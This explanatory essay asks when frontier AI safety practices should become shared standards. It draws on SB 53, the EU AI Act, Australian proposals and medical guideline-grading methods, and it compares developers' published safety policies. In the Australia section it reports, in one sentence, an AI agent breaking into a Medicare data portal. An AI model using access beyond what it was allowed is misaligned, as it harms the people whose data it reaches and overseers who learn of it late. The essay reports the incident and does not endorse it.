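# When AI safety practices should become shared standards across developers

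## From one developer's practice to a shared standard

Companies that build the most capable AI models try to keep them from causing serious harm. They test the models for dangerous capabilities before release, restrict who may use them, guard them against theft and report accidents to the authorities. Their methods differ, and governments, standards bodies and the companies themselves now want to turn some of these measures into common rules. For each measure, someone has to decide whether every developer should do the same thing and how firmly to insist on it.

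British MPs faced this decision during the hearings for *Guardrails for growth* (2026), a report by the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee. Developers told the MPs that they would not release unsafe models. Yet the companies apply different safety thresholds and judge for themselves whether their systems meet them, according to the Society for Computers & Law's summary of the report, *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security Bill*. A threshold here is the point at which a company considers a model too dangerous to release as it stands. Suppose one company holds a model back if it gives a novice any useful help with a biological weapon, and another only if it gives enough help to build one. Both can truthfully promise never to release a model they consider unsafe. A common threshold would remove the difference, but it might be the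 more lenient one. Without a common threshold, the public gets only as much protection as the more lenient company chooses to give.

### Practices, recommendations and their grades

A *safety practice* is something a developer does repeatedly to lower the risk of harm from its models, such as testing for dangerous capabilities before each release. A single emergency repair doesn't qualify. A *shared recommendation* is any advice or rule on a safety practice that applies to all developers in the field, whether or not it is binding. It can be a statute, but not one company's internal policy, however strict.

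Shared recommendations come in three grades, on a scale that began in medicine. Developers should follow a *standard* in practically every case. They should follow a *guideline* in most cases and explain any departure from it. An *option* is a practice they may use, and the field takes no position on whether they should.

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act of 2025, usually called SB 53, contains something close to each grade, although it does not use these names. The examples below come from the copy in AGORA, an online archive of AI policy, titled *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025).

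- A developer must report a critical safety incident, such as a loss of control over a model that injures someone, to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. That is a standard. The only variation makes it stricter: if people are in imminent danger of death or serious injury, the developer has 24 hours to tell a suitable authority.
- Developers must publish their safety documents, but they may black out passages to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. A developer that does so has to describe what kind of material it removed and why, as far as those same concerns allow. This works like a guideline, with a normal course and a duty to justify departures.
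- Large developers must define thresholds for dangerous capabilities, and these "may include multiple-tiered thresholds". Tiers are an option. A company with one threshold and a company with five both comply.

The last example shows that grade and legal force are separate. A binding statute can contain an option, and companies can agree on a standard that no court will enforce. Some wording also fits none of the grades. Under SB 53, developers are "encouraged, but not required" to make disclosures that match or exceed industry best practices. This wording states a preference, which an option does not, but developers can ignore it without having to explain why.

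A *formal standard* is a document that a standards body issues through a set procedure. For example, ISO/IEC 42001, which two international standards bodies published jointly in 2023, sets out requirements for how an organisation manages its AI systems. It is easy to confuse a formal standard with the strictest grade of recommendation, because one formal standard can contain recommendations of every grade. ISO's drafting rules reserve "shall" for requirements, "should" for recommendations and "may" for permissions. Official usage is looser still. In an Effective Altruism Forum post from when the EU's AI Act was only a proposal, O'Keefe, Leung and Anderljung cite a 1998 US government circular that defines standardization as "common and repeated use of rules, conditions, guidelines or characteristics" for products and processes, which covers almost any shared habit.

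### The usual path

The post by O'Keefe and colleagues is mainly about how a safety practice gets from the people who invent it into law. In the United States, they write, the path often looks roughly like this:

1. Safety experts in industry, working in loose and informal networks, identify and develop practices and converge on the ones they think best.
2. Private standards bodies turn some of these practices into formal standards. They work by consensus among many parties, with procedural safeguards such as open participation, a balance of interests and a chance to appeal.
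3. If the government passes regulation to which some of the standards are suited, it incorporates them into domestic law. Often the law simply points to the document instead of repeating its contents.
4. International bodies such as ISO try to harmonise standards across countries and between standards bodies, so that a standard from one country can eventually take effect in others.

Most of the rewriting happens at the second step. Engineers can share a practice that nobody has fully specified, and each company can carry it out a little differently, but a newcomer who wants to copy it or a court that has to enforce it needs a precise text. For example, a legal duty to report accidents needs a definition of an accident and a deadline, such as California's 15 days, even if everyone already agrees that developers should report promptly. O'Keefe and colleagues also expect the second step to spare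 legislators technical judgements they lack the expertise to make, and they note that a standards body can revise a document faster than a government can revise a regulation.

They are careful not to endorse this path as the best one. Industry employees make up much of standards bodies' membership, which raises the risk that companies will shape the rules to suit themselves. The process favours uniformity over experiment, and it is slow, though faster than many government procedures. The public also has less say because the bodies are private, and the finished documents often cost hundreds of dollars each. One commenter on the post, who had written an earlier report on the subject, added that standards are good at spreading practices from the leading companies to everyone else but have difficulty influencing the leaders. This matters a good deal for AI because, if the newest models carry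 the gravest risks, the companies that most need a standard may be the last it reaches.

O'Keefe and colleagues also warn that formal standardization is a sensible next step for some consensus best practices "but by no means all" of them, because the benefits may not justify the large amount of time and money it takes to set a standard. They do not give a test for telling which practices are worth standardizing.

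Not every practice goes through the steps in order. In the findings of SB 53, California's legislators wrote that the major developers had already made it an industry best practice to write and publish *frontier AI frameworks*, documents that describe how a company assesses and manages catastrophic risk. But they also found that not every developer reported consistently or fully enough to protect the public, so they made the frameworks compulsory for large developers. The practice went from informal convergence to law without going through a standards body.

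### Why the label has consequences

A formal standard can have effects before any legislator acts. Rival companies that agree on how to run their businesses may break competition law, but US law gives special protection to genuine standard-setting, so O'Keefe and colleagues regard it as a less risky way for AI companies to work together on safety. They also note that the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, has repeatedly implied that some of the laws it enforces may require companies to comply with best practices and independent standards, or that compliance may at least count as evidence in a company's favour. Private auditors can also base certification schemes on a formal standard.

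Where legislators do act, they attach different consequences to the label in different places.

California's SB 53 applies mainly to what it calls large frontier developers, which are companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue that train models with more than 10^26 computing operations (Davis Wright Tremaine, *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law*, 2025). The law firm reads the law as a retreat by its sponsor from direct mandates on how companies operate, in favour of transparency and reporting. Each of these developers must publish a framework and comply with it. The Governor of California (2025) wrote in an official summary that the framework must describe how the company *has incorporated* national standards, international standards and "industry-consensus best practices". The statute is slightly weaker, because it requires a developer to describe how it *approaches*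 incorporating them. A developer that examined a standard and rejected it for stated reasons would seem to meet that requirement.

Under another clause, a large developer that fails to comply with its own framework faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation. So once a company writes a best practice into its framework as a commitment, the practice binds that company even though the state never ordered anyone to adopt it. The company can remove the practice, but if the change is material it must publish the new framework and a justification within 30 days. In effect the law treats such practices much as a guideline would, except that each company picks its own. The list of definitions in AGORA's copy of the law has no entry for "industry consensus", so a company has room to argue that a practice does or doesn't qualify.

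A second mechanism in SB 53 can turn guidance into a duty. The Office of Emergency Services may designate a federal law, regulation or guidance document on incident reporting if its requirements are at least about as strict as California's. A developer may then declare that it will follow the federal document instead of the state rules. Once it does, failing to meet the document's standards violates California law. Non-binding federal guidance could therefore become enforceable, but only against developers that chose to follow it.

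In the European Union, the steps come in a different order. O'Keefe and colleagues describe the common European strategy as passing a generally phrased law first and leaving standards bodies to work out the details later. The AI Act fits that description. Its Article 55 requires providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk (roughly, the most capable ones) to evaluate their models, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and keep the models secure, but it gives little detail on how. Until a European standard is available, providers may rely on a code of practice to demonstrate compliance. The European Commission published such a code, drafted by independent experts, in July 2025.

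Signing the code of practice is voluntary, but a provider that neither adheres to an approved code nor follows a harmonised standard (a formal standard that European standards bodies write at the Commission's request) must show the Commission some other adequate means of compliance. The harmonised standard, when it comes, will carry more weight than the code. Article 55 gives a provider that follows it a *presumption of conformity*, meaning that authorities start by assuming the provider meets its duties, so far as the standard covers them. The same safety practice could therefore be worth more to a company in a harmonised standard than in the code.

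**Australia.** In March 2026 the Australian government published expectations for AI infrastructure, which the law firm Clayton Utz describes in *From Principles to Power Points* as guidance, not law. In July the government promised binding "Australian Standards for AI" in the Prime Minister's release *AI in Australia's interests*, which dealt mostly with the electricity, water and location of data centres. An OpenAI agent had broken into a Medicare data portal in June, but the government did not hear of it until September, as Information Age reports in *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach*. On 10 November ministers announced that the standards would also cover the safety of frontier models, with a new regulator and "significant penalties".

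Piper Alderman's *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI* (2026), another law firm's account, lists six proposed duties. Companies would have to maintain security controls, manage serious risks, allow independent evaluation, notify the government of incidents rapidly, publish safety frameworks and "respond to updated standards and rules as technologies change". The announcement leaves unclear whether "respond" means to comply with a new standard, or to consider it and give reasons for any departure. If companies must comply, whoever updates a standard also changes what Australian law requires, with no new vote in parliament. If they only have to consider it and explain departures, the duty is closer to a guideline. Piper Alderman notes that the announcement also leaves open which companies the rules will cover, what counts as an incident and how quickly companies must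 report one. Mayger's *Australia to set up AI safety regulator with powers to penalise companies* (2026) reports that officials were still writing the bills in November. A parliamentary committee has since made 46 recommendations, but Piper Alderman's *Australia’s AI Inquiry* (2026) points out that these do not themselves change the law.

"Standards" in the Australian name means legislation, not documents from a standards body, and not necessarily the strictest grade of rules. Lawmakers in three jurisdictions have tied, or plan to tie, legal effects to words like "standard", "best practice" and "consensus", so someone who helps to apply such a label to a safety practice may give it legal effects they didn't intend.

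### Criteria for the decision

O'Keefe and colleagues leave out a test for when a practice should become a shared standard. Such a test could draw on criteria from medicine and economics, which have dealt with this decision for much longer. Nobody appears to have set out a full list of criteria for AI safety, so applying these is an inference, and some may fit badly.

One criterion is *unwarranted variation*, meaning differences between developers' practices that are not explained by differences in risk, circumstances or legitimate preference. Another is the strength of the evidence that the practice reduces real harm and does not merely improve a *surrogate outcome*, something measured in its place, such as a test score. The third is whether the *uniformity gain*, the benefit that arises only because developers all do the same thing, outweighs the drawbacks of uniformity. These include the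 risk of *lock-in*, where a practice persists because everyone has adopted it, even though a better one exists.

The difference between the two companies' thresholds for biological weapons may well be unwarranted, but it does not show which threshold is right, and a rule requiring a single threshold could spread the worse one. Good evidence for one threshold would help settle which is right, but it would not establish the need for a common rule. Both companies might adopt the better threshold on their own after seeing the evidence, or their models might differ so much that each needs its own threshold. A uniformity gain is also an unreliable guide on its own. If every developer ran the same test in the same way, outsiders could compare the results across companies even if the test had no bearing on whether anyone can build a weapon.

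## How medicine decides what deserves a guideline

Medical organisations decide separately which topics deserve a guideline and how firm the advice on each topic should be. A common and deadly disease may be an urgent topic even if experts conclude that two treatments are equally acceptable. If doctors agree on how to treat a minor complaint, firm advice is easy to write but hardly worth writing.

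Doctors give the word "guideline" a broader meaning than it has in the three-grade scale. In 1990 a committee of the Institute of Medicine, a body that advised the US government on health, defined practice guidelines as "systematically developed statements to assist practitioner and patient decisions" about care. A guideline in this sense can contain advice of every grade. The definition also includes patients in the decision, and AI safety has no obvious counterpart to them.

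### Choosing the topics

A US law of 1989 created an agency to promote the assessment of health technologies, such as drugs, scans and operations, and told it to work out which ones were most important to evaluate. The agency asked the Institute of Medicine for a method. The result was the Institute of Medicine's *Setting Priorities for Health Technologies Assessment* (1992), which proposes seven criteria:

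- *Prevalence* is the number of people per 1,000 in the general population who have the condition.
- *Burden of illness* is the quality-adjusted life expectancy that a patient on conventional treatment loses, compared with someone of the same age who doesn't have the condition. Quality-adjusted life expectancy counts a year in poor health as less than a full year.
- *Cost* is the total cost of conventional care per patient.
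- *Variation in rates of use* shows how much the use of a treatment differs from place to place. The measure is the coefficient of variation, which is the standard deviation divided by the mean.
- *Potential to change health outcomes* is the expected effect of an assessment's results on patients.
- *Potential to change costs* is the expected effect of the results on the cost of the illness.
- *Potential to inform ethical, legal or social issues* covers matters that the other six miss, such as a treatment that reaches some groups of patients and not others.

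Three years later, the Institute of Medicine's *Setting Priorities for Clinical Practice Guidelines* addressed how to choose guideline topics and reprinted the summary of the 1992 report, with its seven criteria, as an appendix. Those criteria were developed for a related task, choosing which topics are worth assessing. A high score therefore does not show which treatment is best, or that doctors should all use the same one.

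The committee took wide variation as a sign that doctors disagree about the right care, and so thought an assessment might do a lot of good by bringing them closer together. Researchers had already calculated the coefficient of variation for a number of procedures across small geographic areas.

A panel estimates an assessment's potential to change health outcomes by multiplying the probability of a change by its size. It has to consider whether the assessment is likely to find a large difference between treatments, and whether administrators and insurers will act on the finding, doctors will change their habits and patients will accept the new treatment. The panel disregards the direction of the change, so an assessment that would raise costs scores as high as one that would cut them by the same amount.

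Harm to other people counts towards the burden of an illness. The committee gives the example of drink-driving. For each drinking driver who dies in a crash, an average of 0.7 other people die, and the years of life they lose count towards the burden of alcohol abuse.

The committee rejected one criterion, whether enough data exist to complete an assessment. Its members argued that if a topic is important enough, the right response to missing data is to start collecting them. They wanted staff to score even topics that nobody could yet assess, because a high score could help shape the country's research agenda. In the meantime, the agency could publish a statement that the data were missing and call for research.

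Topics the agency had already assessed could be considered again, competing with new ones on the same criteria. A new competing technology, a change in how common the disease is, or a good study that contradicts the earlier conclusion might prompt a second look. Before starting again, staff would check whether the new information could change the advice. Suppose a rival scanner costs $300 more per patient. If the agency would still recommend the old scanner even if the rival were perfectly accurate, there is no point in reassessing either until the rival's price falls.

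### The priority score

The Institute of Medicine committee combined the criteria in a formula. Each criterion has a weight, W, for its importance, and each topic has a score, S, on each criterion. The priority score is

PS = W₁ ln S₁ + W₂ ln S₂ + … + W₇ ln S₇

where ln is the natural logarithm. Adding logarithms amounts to multiplying the original numbers, because ln a + ln b = ln(a × b). The weights become powers, because W ln S = ln(S^W). Undoing the logarithm therefore gives

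e^PS = S₁^W₁ × S₂^W₂ × … × S₇^W₇

Both versions rank the topics in the same order, since e^PS rises with PS. A 10 percent rise in a criterion's score raises the multiplied total by 10 percent if the criterion has a weight of 1, and by about 20 percent if it has a weight of 2.

The committee multiplied for two reasons. First, people usually think of the damage from a disease as the number of patients times the burden on each, times the cost of each, and so on. Second, multiplying makes the choice of units harmless. In a plain weighted sum, switching from cases per 1,000 people to cases per 100,000 would make the prevalence term 100 times larger, and it could outweigh all the others. With logarithms, the switch adds the same amount, W ln 100, to every topic's score, so the ranking doesn't change.

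A panel that broadly represents everyone with an interest in health care sets the weights. Its members vote on which criterion is least important and give it a weight of 1. They weight the others relative to that one, up to a maximum of 5, then discuss the results, vote again and take the average. The formula uses measured values for prevalence, cost and variation. For each of the other four criteria, a panel gives the topic that ranks highest a 5 and the one that ranks lowest a 1, and places the rest in between.

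The committee worked through two topics, a cardiac condition and an acute surgical procedure:

| Criterion | Weight | Cardiac: S | Surgical: S | Cardiac: W ln S | Surgical: W ln S |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prevalence (per 1,000) | 1.6 | 30 | 100 | 5.44 | 7.37 |
| Burden of illness | 2.25 | 4.3 | 1.7 | 3.28 | 1.19 |
| Cost (dollars a year) | 1.5 | 9,000 | 1,800 | 13.66 | 11.24 |
| Variation in rates of use | 1.2 | 0.36 | 0.17 | −1.23 | −2.13 |
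| Potential to change outcomes | 2.0 | 3.2 | 3.7 | 2.33 | 2.62 |
| Potential to change costs | 1.5 | 4 | 2 | 2.08 | 1.04 |
| Ethical, legal and social issues | 1.0 | 2 | 1 | 0.69 | 0 |
| **Priority score** | | | | **26.25** | **21.34** |

The prevalence entry for the cardiac condition, for example, is 1.6 × ln 30 = 1.6 × 3.40 = 5.44. The variation entries are negative because the logarithm of any number between 0 and 1 is negative.

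The cardiac condition ranks higher than the surgical procedure, mainly because it costs five times as much to treat and places a greater burden on each patient. The surgical procedure is more than three times as common, and an assessment of it has slightly more potential to change health outcomes. Because the scores are logarithms, the gap of 4.91 means that the cardiac condition scores more than 130 times as high on the multiplied scale.

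A criterion does not change the total when its *score* is 1, since ln 1 = 0. In explaining the formula, the committee made a small error and said this of a *weight* of 1. The ethical, legal and social criterion has a weight of 1 in the example and still adds 0.69 to the cardiac condition's total.

A more serious problem, which the committee recognised, is that prevalence and cost tend to dominate the score. They are real quantities that can vary enormously, while the panel's ratings run only from 1 to 5. With the weights in the example, raising a topic's burden rating from 1 to 5 adds 2.25 × ln 5 = 3.62 to its score. Multiplying its cost per patient by about 11 adds the same amount.

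The committee wanted officials to use judgment when applying the scores. An advisory council would review the list and could sort the topics into broad bands, so that the scores wouldn't look more precise than they were. In rare cases, the health secretary could set the ranking aside.

*Setting priorities and selecting topics for clinical practice guidelines*, a review of how guideline groups choose their topics, reduces the criteria to two main ones: the prevalence and health burden of a condition, and the cost implications. It also reports the Institute's advice that analysis should not replace consensus-building among the people concerned, and that a group should write down its criteria whatever method it uses. Six of the sources it reviewed described factors for setting priorities, but none gave a practical example of a group using the process to select a topic. The Institute's committee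 had ranked ten topics in a 1991 pilot. This is thin evidence that the formula picks the right topics, though the criteria are still useful as a list of things to consider.

### How firm the advice should be

In 1990 David Eddy, then at Duke University, wrote a series of articles in the *Journal of the American Medical Association* about practice policies, his general term for recommendations on care. Such policies, he wrote, are meant to anticipate and simplify decisions that doctors and patients would otherwise make one at a time. A policy's grade depends on how well doctors understand the outcomes of a treatment and how far patients agree about the treatment.

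The Institute of Medicine's *Clinical Practice Guidelines* (1990) quotes the conditions for a standard from a then unpublished work. The conditions for a guideline appear elsewhere in the National Academies Press text of the book.

- For a *standard*, the health and economic consequences must be "sufficiently well known to permit meaningful decisions". There must also be "virtual unanimity among patients" about whether the intervention is desirable or undesirable, and about its proper use or nonuse.
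- For a *guideline*, the outcomes must be "well enough understood to permit meaningful decisions about its proper use". The people who prefer the intervention, or prefer to avoid it, must form "an appreciable but not unanimous majority".
- An *option*, by elimination, is a practice that fails one of the conditions for a guideline. Either doctors don't understand its outcomes well enough, or they do but patients have no clear preference.

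A standard and a guideline require almost the same knowledge of a treatment's outcomes, so better evidence alone cannot turn one into the other. If patients understand the outcomes and still want different things, another trial won't make them agree. When a practice is only an option, the right response depends on why. More research may help if doctors don't know what a treatment does, but if patients are evenly divided, it is sensible to let each of them choose.

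Corticosteroids for severe COVID-19 are a fairly clear case. *How to recognize a trustworthy clinical practice guideline* cites a COVID-19 drug guideline that strongly recommends them for patients with severe or critical disease. Large trials had found that the drugs reduce deaths among these patients, and few people that ill would refuse a cheap drug that improves their chance of survival. Both conditions for a standard seem to hold. But patients must also agree about proper use, so the standard covers only the severely ill, not everyone who tests positive.

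Suppose an operation reliably eases a man's urinary symptoms but often affects his sex life, and surgeons know how often each happens. With the same medical evidence, the operation could be a standard if nearly every informed patient chose it, but would be a guideline if 80 in 100 did and an option if 50 in 100 did.

Like Eddy's scheme, the later and widely used GRADE system combines evidence with patients' wishes, although the Danish definitions in *Nonpharmacological Treatment of Persistent Postconcussion Symptoms in Adults* require only that a majority of patients would want a treatment before guideline writers strongly recommend it. Experts may also agree to defer a guideline instead of grading the practice if evidence or consensus is lacking, according to a National Academies Press text on guideline development.

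Routine antibiotics for sore throats are harder to classify. An article from the American Academy of Family Physicians uses them as an example of care that doctors should avoid because it has no benefit, causes harm or is poor value. This looks like a standard against the treatment, though many patients ask for it. Overuse also breeds resistant bacteria, which harm people who never saw the doctor. The Institute's burden of illness would include that harm, but a condition about what patients want does not account for it.

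### From doctors to AI developers

The Institute of Medicine committee discussed how other organisations might adapt its process for purposes beyond technology assessment. Applying its criteria to AI safety goes much further and depends on several assumptions that hold better for doctors than for AI developers.

Doctors treat so many patients that researchers can compare thousands who received a treatment with thousands who did not. Only a small number of companies build the most capable AI models, so nobody can compare a thousand releases that followed a safety test with a thousand that didn't. With so few companies, the measure of variation is also unstable. Suppose five developers spend 10, 10, 10, 10 and 30 days testing a model before release. The coefficient of variation is 0.57. If the fifth company closes, the coefficient drops to zero, and the priority formula can't be calculated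 because zero has no logarithm. Some safety practices do allow large comparisons. A filter that blocks requests for help with fraud acts on a very large number of conversations, so a developer could test it much as doctors test a drug, by switching it on for a random group of users.

Prevalence is also a poor measure for rare and severe harms, because a harm that has never happened has a prevalence of zero. Following the committee's practice of multiplying a probability by a size, a panel could use the expected number of victims instead. But if one expert puts the yearly probability of a disaster at 1 in 100 and another at 1 in 10,000, their disagreement changes the priority score by 1.6 × ln 100 = 7.37, using the weight from the committee's example. That is more than the gap between the cardiac condition and the surgical procedure, so the ranking would depend mostly on which expert the panel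 believed.

The same lack of observable outcomes affects the grade. Doctors can count deaths among their patients, but a developer that tightens its security and suffers no theft can't tell whether anyone would otherwise have stolen the model. If a practice's outcomes are not well enough understood, it can only be an option, however bad the harm it is meant to prevent, because the conditions don't include severity. For example, the two companies hold a model back at different levels of help with a biological weapon. If nobody knows how much either threshold lowers the risk, both are options and the field doesn't favor either one.

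That seems too weak an answer to a threat of this size, and it is a good reason to keep the choice of topics separate from the grade. Thresholds for biological weapons can rank near the top of the list because the harm is so severe, even when the evidence does not yet support firm advice about them. When an important topic lacked data, the committee's response was to get the data, and that advice transfers fairly easily to AI.

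The data is harder to get in AI, however. The committee could use records from Medicare, the US public insurance programme for older people, and from private insurers. Both need records of what doctors do because they pay for it. No outside payer keeps comparable records of how AI companies test or guard their models. The companies hold most of the information, and California's SB 53 lets them black out trade secrets in the safety documents they publish. Outsiders can also learn of harm late, as the Australian government did with the break-in at its health data portal.

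Commercial rivalry is another difference. A cardiologist seldom gains when patients at another hospital do badly, whereas an AI company may win customers if a rival has to delay a release. A rich company might support an expensive test partly because smaller competitors can't afford it. But companies may also want their rivals to be safe, since a serious accident at one could bring stricter regulation and public distrust on all of them.

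Medicine also has conflicts of interest. The committee feared that if anyone could vote on topics, lobbying organisations would stuff the ballot box for a single technology. It wanted a process in which no organisation could force a nomination onto the list or keep one off. The Institute of Medicine's *Guidelines for Clinical Practice* (1992) lists competition, rationing and medical liability among the issues people had linked to guidelines. Conflicts of interest are probably much greater in AI safety, because many of the people who know a practice best work for the companies that would have to follow it.

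### Whose preferences replace the patient's

A patient bears most of the risk of a treatment and has a say in whether to accept it. In AI safety, these roles fall to different people. If a rule gave outside experts a month to test each new model before its release, the developer would pay for the delay, its customers would wait longer, and the public would get whatever protection the tests provide.

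If developers took the patient's place, a standard would need virtual unanimity among the companies it binds. Any one of them could block it, and the company most likely to do so is the one whose practice worries everyone else. A panel needs developers' evidence on what a test costs and whether it is feasible, but knowing those things doesn't mean developers should decide how much risk other people bear.

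Customers are a better substitute when the harm falls on them. If a chatbot gives careless financial advice, the customer who follows it loses the money. Some customers may want a cautious product with many warnings while others prefer a blunt one, and an option lets companies serve both. But a customer who willingly uses a model with weak safeguards against biological misuse accepts a risk on behalf of people who have never heard of the product.

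For harms of that kind, the public seems the closest match to the patient, but medicine's condition about patients' preferences only partly applies. When patients disagree about an operation, a guideline lets each of them have what they want, whereas members of the public can't each choose whether a company releases a dangerous model. If 90 percent of people want the month of testing and 10 percent would rather have the model sooner, one group has to accept the other's choice. Making the rule a guideline instead of a standard would not respect everyone's preference, because it would let each developer decide.

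The usual reason for relaxing advice when people disagree therefore doesn't apply. The choice has to be collective, and a legislature could make it, or a panel like the one that sets the Institute of Medicine's weights. The committee wanted that panel to reflect the whole health care constituency because the panel's purpose was "to characterize the preferences of society". Contagious disease may be a closer parallel to AI safety than surgery is, since one person's refusal of treatment can endanger others. The committee named it as a case where costs often fall on people other than the patient.

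Replacing patients with the public also brings practical difficulties. A National Academies Press discussion of patient autonomy warns against assuming that patients can always understand their options well enough to make an informed decision. The warning applies even more to voters polled about an unfamiliar test for an event that has never happened. A model released in California may also harm people in other countries who have no vote there.

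One way to adapt the condition is to require that the people exposed to the harm, or a body that represents them, would broadly accept the practice and its costs if they understood both. Disagreement among developers would then not be enough to weaken a recommendation, though differences between their models could be. For example, a company whose model lacks knowledge of biology has a good reason to skip a test for help with biological weapons, and a guideline would let it give that reason. Being willing to take a larger risk is not a good reason for a company with a capable model to skip the test, because most of the risk falls on other people.

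## Variation in practice between developers

If developers that face the same risk act differently for no good reason, some of them are probably doing worse than they could. The argument has four premises:

1. Several developers face the same risk.
2. They handle it in different ways.
3. No difference in their models, circumstances or legitimate preferences explains this.
4. Their ways of handling it are not equally good.

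If all four premises are true, at least one developer could protect people better by copying another. The fourth is easy to overlook but necessary. If two filters block harmful requests equally well, nobody is worse off because companies use different ones. The argument doesn't establish which company should change, and even the best practice in use may be poor.

The third premise causes the most trouble, because almost any company can point to something unusual about its situation. Medical researchers have been testing such explanations since the 1970s.

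### Surgery rates in Vermont

In *Small Area Variations in Health Care Delivery* (1973), John Wennberg and Alan Gittelsohn divided Vermont into 13 areas according to where people usually went to hospital. They counted the operations that each area's residents had in a year and adjusted the figures for age. These are some of the rates per 10,000 people:

| Operation | Lowest area | Whole state | Highest area | Highest ÷ lowest |
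|---|---|---|---|---|
| Removal of the tonsils | 13 | 43 | 151 | 11.6 |
| Removal of the appendix | 10 | 18 | 32 | 3.2 |
| Removal of the womb (women only) | 20 | 30 | 60 | 3.0 |
| Hernia repair (men only) | 29 | 41 | 48 | 1.7 |

People in one part of a small, fairly uniform state are unlikely to have had eleven times as much tonsil disease as people in another. Wennberg and Floyd Fowler later surveyed households in several of the areas and found that residents were similar in how ill they were, in their income and insurance, and in how easily they could see a doctor. The third premise needs this kind of evidence to support it.

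Rates varied least for hernias, which are easy to diagnose and which most doctors agreed to repair, and most for tonsils, where doctors disagreed about when to operate. Much of the variation therefore seemed to come from doctors' opinions. But Wennberg and Gittelsohn could not tell from the rates alone whether the area with 151 tonsil operations was doing too many or the area with 13 too few, and they took both possibilities seriously.

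Wennberg later called such unexplained differences unwarranted. He also sorted care into three categories, because variation means something different in each.

- *Effective care* has proven benefits that far outweigh its harms, so nearly every eligible patient should get it. Beta-blockers after a heart attack were a standard example. Variation means that some patients are going without.
- *Preference-sensitive care* involves a real choice between treatments with different benefits and drawbacks. Rates can properly differ if patients want different things, though in practice they often follow the local doctors' views.
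- *Supply-sensitive care* includes specialist visits, scans and days in hospital. Patients get more of it where there are more beds and specialists, often with no sign of better results.

These categories apply to AI only by analogy. Limiting who can copy a model may be like effective care, since a company that lets every employee do it is falling short of good practice. How blunt a chatbot should be with customers is closer to a matter of preference. The supply-sensitive category is the most instructive, because the amount of testing may depend on how many specialists a company employs rather than on how dangerous its model is. A small safety team explains why a company runs fewer tests, but running fewer is justified only if the company's model is also less dangerous.

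### What twelve published policies share

Most of what outsiders know about developers' practices comes from their published safety policies. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) compares those of twelve companies as they stood in December 2025. METR, a research organisation that introduced the idea of such policies in 2023, looked for nine elements:

| Element | Policies that contain it |
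|---|---|
| Safeguards on released models | 12 |
| Internal or external oversight of the policy | 12 |
| A process for updating the policy | 12 |
| Security for model weights | 11 |
| Capability thresholds | 9 |
| Conditions for halting release | 9 |
| Timing and frequency of tests | 9 |
| Conditions for halting development | 8 |
| Tests designed to bring out a model's full abilities | 7 |

*Model weights* are the numbers that make up a trained model. Anyone who steals them can run the model without the developer's safeguards. A *capability threshold* is a level of dangerous ability at which the developer must add protections.

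The table shows whether a policy includes an element, not how strict that element is. All twelve policies provide for oversight, for example, but this could be an outside audit at one company and an internal committee at another. Two of the three elements that all twelve share concern how a company runs its policy. The third, safeguards on released models, can range from training a model to refuse harmful requests to monitoring every conversation.

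The policies differ more in their details. Meta's thresholds cover cyberattacks and chemical and biological weapons. Google DeepMind's also cover harmful manipulation and models that might undermine human control. Cohere's policy has no capability thresholds, and the risks it lists include insecure code and illegal discrimination.

Companies also disagree about what should trigger a response. Most of the nine with thresholds base them on what a model could help someone do. xAI instead limits how the model behaves, requiring it to answer fewer than 1 in 20 restricted questions about biology and chemistry. A model with expert knowledge of biological weapons would cross a capability threshold but could pass xAI's test by refusing to answer. *Implementing Frontier AI Frameworks*, a report by the Frontier Model Forum (an industry body whose members include Anthropic, Google and OpenAI), treats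 these as two stages. A capability threshold shows that a model needs safeguards, and a deployment threshold then determines whether they are good enough for release. xAI's limit resembles a deployment threshold, but no clear capability threshold comes before it.

The required safeguards vary as well. xAI says its security is sufficient to stop a motivated thief who doesn't work for a state. G42, based in Abu Dhabi, requires at the second of its four levels that even state-sponsored groups be highly unlikely to obtain a model. Meta's strictest level calls for protection against theft "insofar as is technically feasible and commercially practicable", so the protection required depends partly on what Meta considers affordable.

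Some of this variation is probably warranted. According to the Frontier Model Forum, companies' approaches differ to suit the ways they develop and release their models. Meta bases its security for moderate-risk models on how it plans to release them, which makes sense because there is no point in guarding weights that the company intends to publish. But anyone can strip the safeguards from a model once its weights are published, so a plan to publish them is also a reason for more caution about releasing the model at all.

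### One threshold in three policies

The biology thresholds of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind are a good test of the third premise, because all three companies offer highly capable general-purpose models to the public. The Anthropic wording below comes from version 2.2 of its policy, which the company has since replaced. OpenAI's "High" level comes from its *Preparedness Framework* (2025).

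| | Anthropic, CBRN-3 | OpenAI, High | Google DeepMind, CBRN uplift level 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weapons covered | Chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear | Biological and chemical | Chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear |
| Who gets help | People with a basic technical background, such as a science degree | "Novices", meaning anyone with a basic relevant technical background | People with low to medium resources |
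| How much help | "Significantly" helps | "Meaningful" help that enables them to succeed | Enough to add expected harm "at severe scale" |
| With what result | They make or obtain a weapon and deploy it | They create a known threat | Harm in a set of reference scenarios |
| Compared with | Not stated in the threshold | Tools available in 2021 | A world without generative AI |

The definitions look similar, but they could classify the same model differently. A model that helps only trained microbiologists, including some with very little money, could cross Google DeepMind's threshold, which concerns resources, but not OpenAI's or Anthropic's, which concern people with basic training. Read literally, OpenAI's definition would cover a model that helps a novice grow a known pathogen but not spread it. Anthropic's would not, because it also requires help with deploying the weapon.

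The choice of baseline could matter even more. Suppose a novice's chance of making a weapon is 1 in 1,000 with the tools of 2021, 5 in 1,000 with AI models already on the market, and 6 in 1,000 with a new model. The new model makes success six times as likely as it was in 2021, but only a fifth more likely than it is with existing models. A company that always compares its models with the latest alternatives could release one after another, each slightly more helpful than the last, without ever crossing its own threshold. The Frontier Model Forum calls this "risk creep". It also notes that a fixed baseline can hold back a careful company while less careful rivals go ahead.

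Anthropic's standard for safeguards includes a baseline, although its threshold doesn't specify one. Testers have to show that attackers are highly unlikely to be able to consistently get information that makes them much more dangerous "relative to other available tools". If those tools include competitors' models, the baseline changes whenever a competitor releases a new model.

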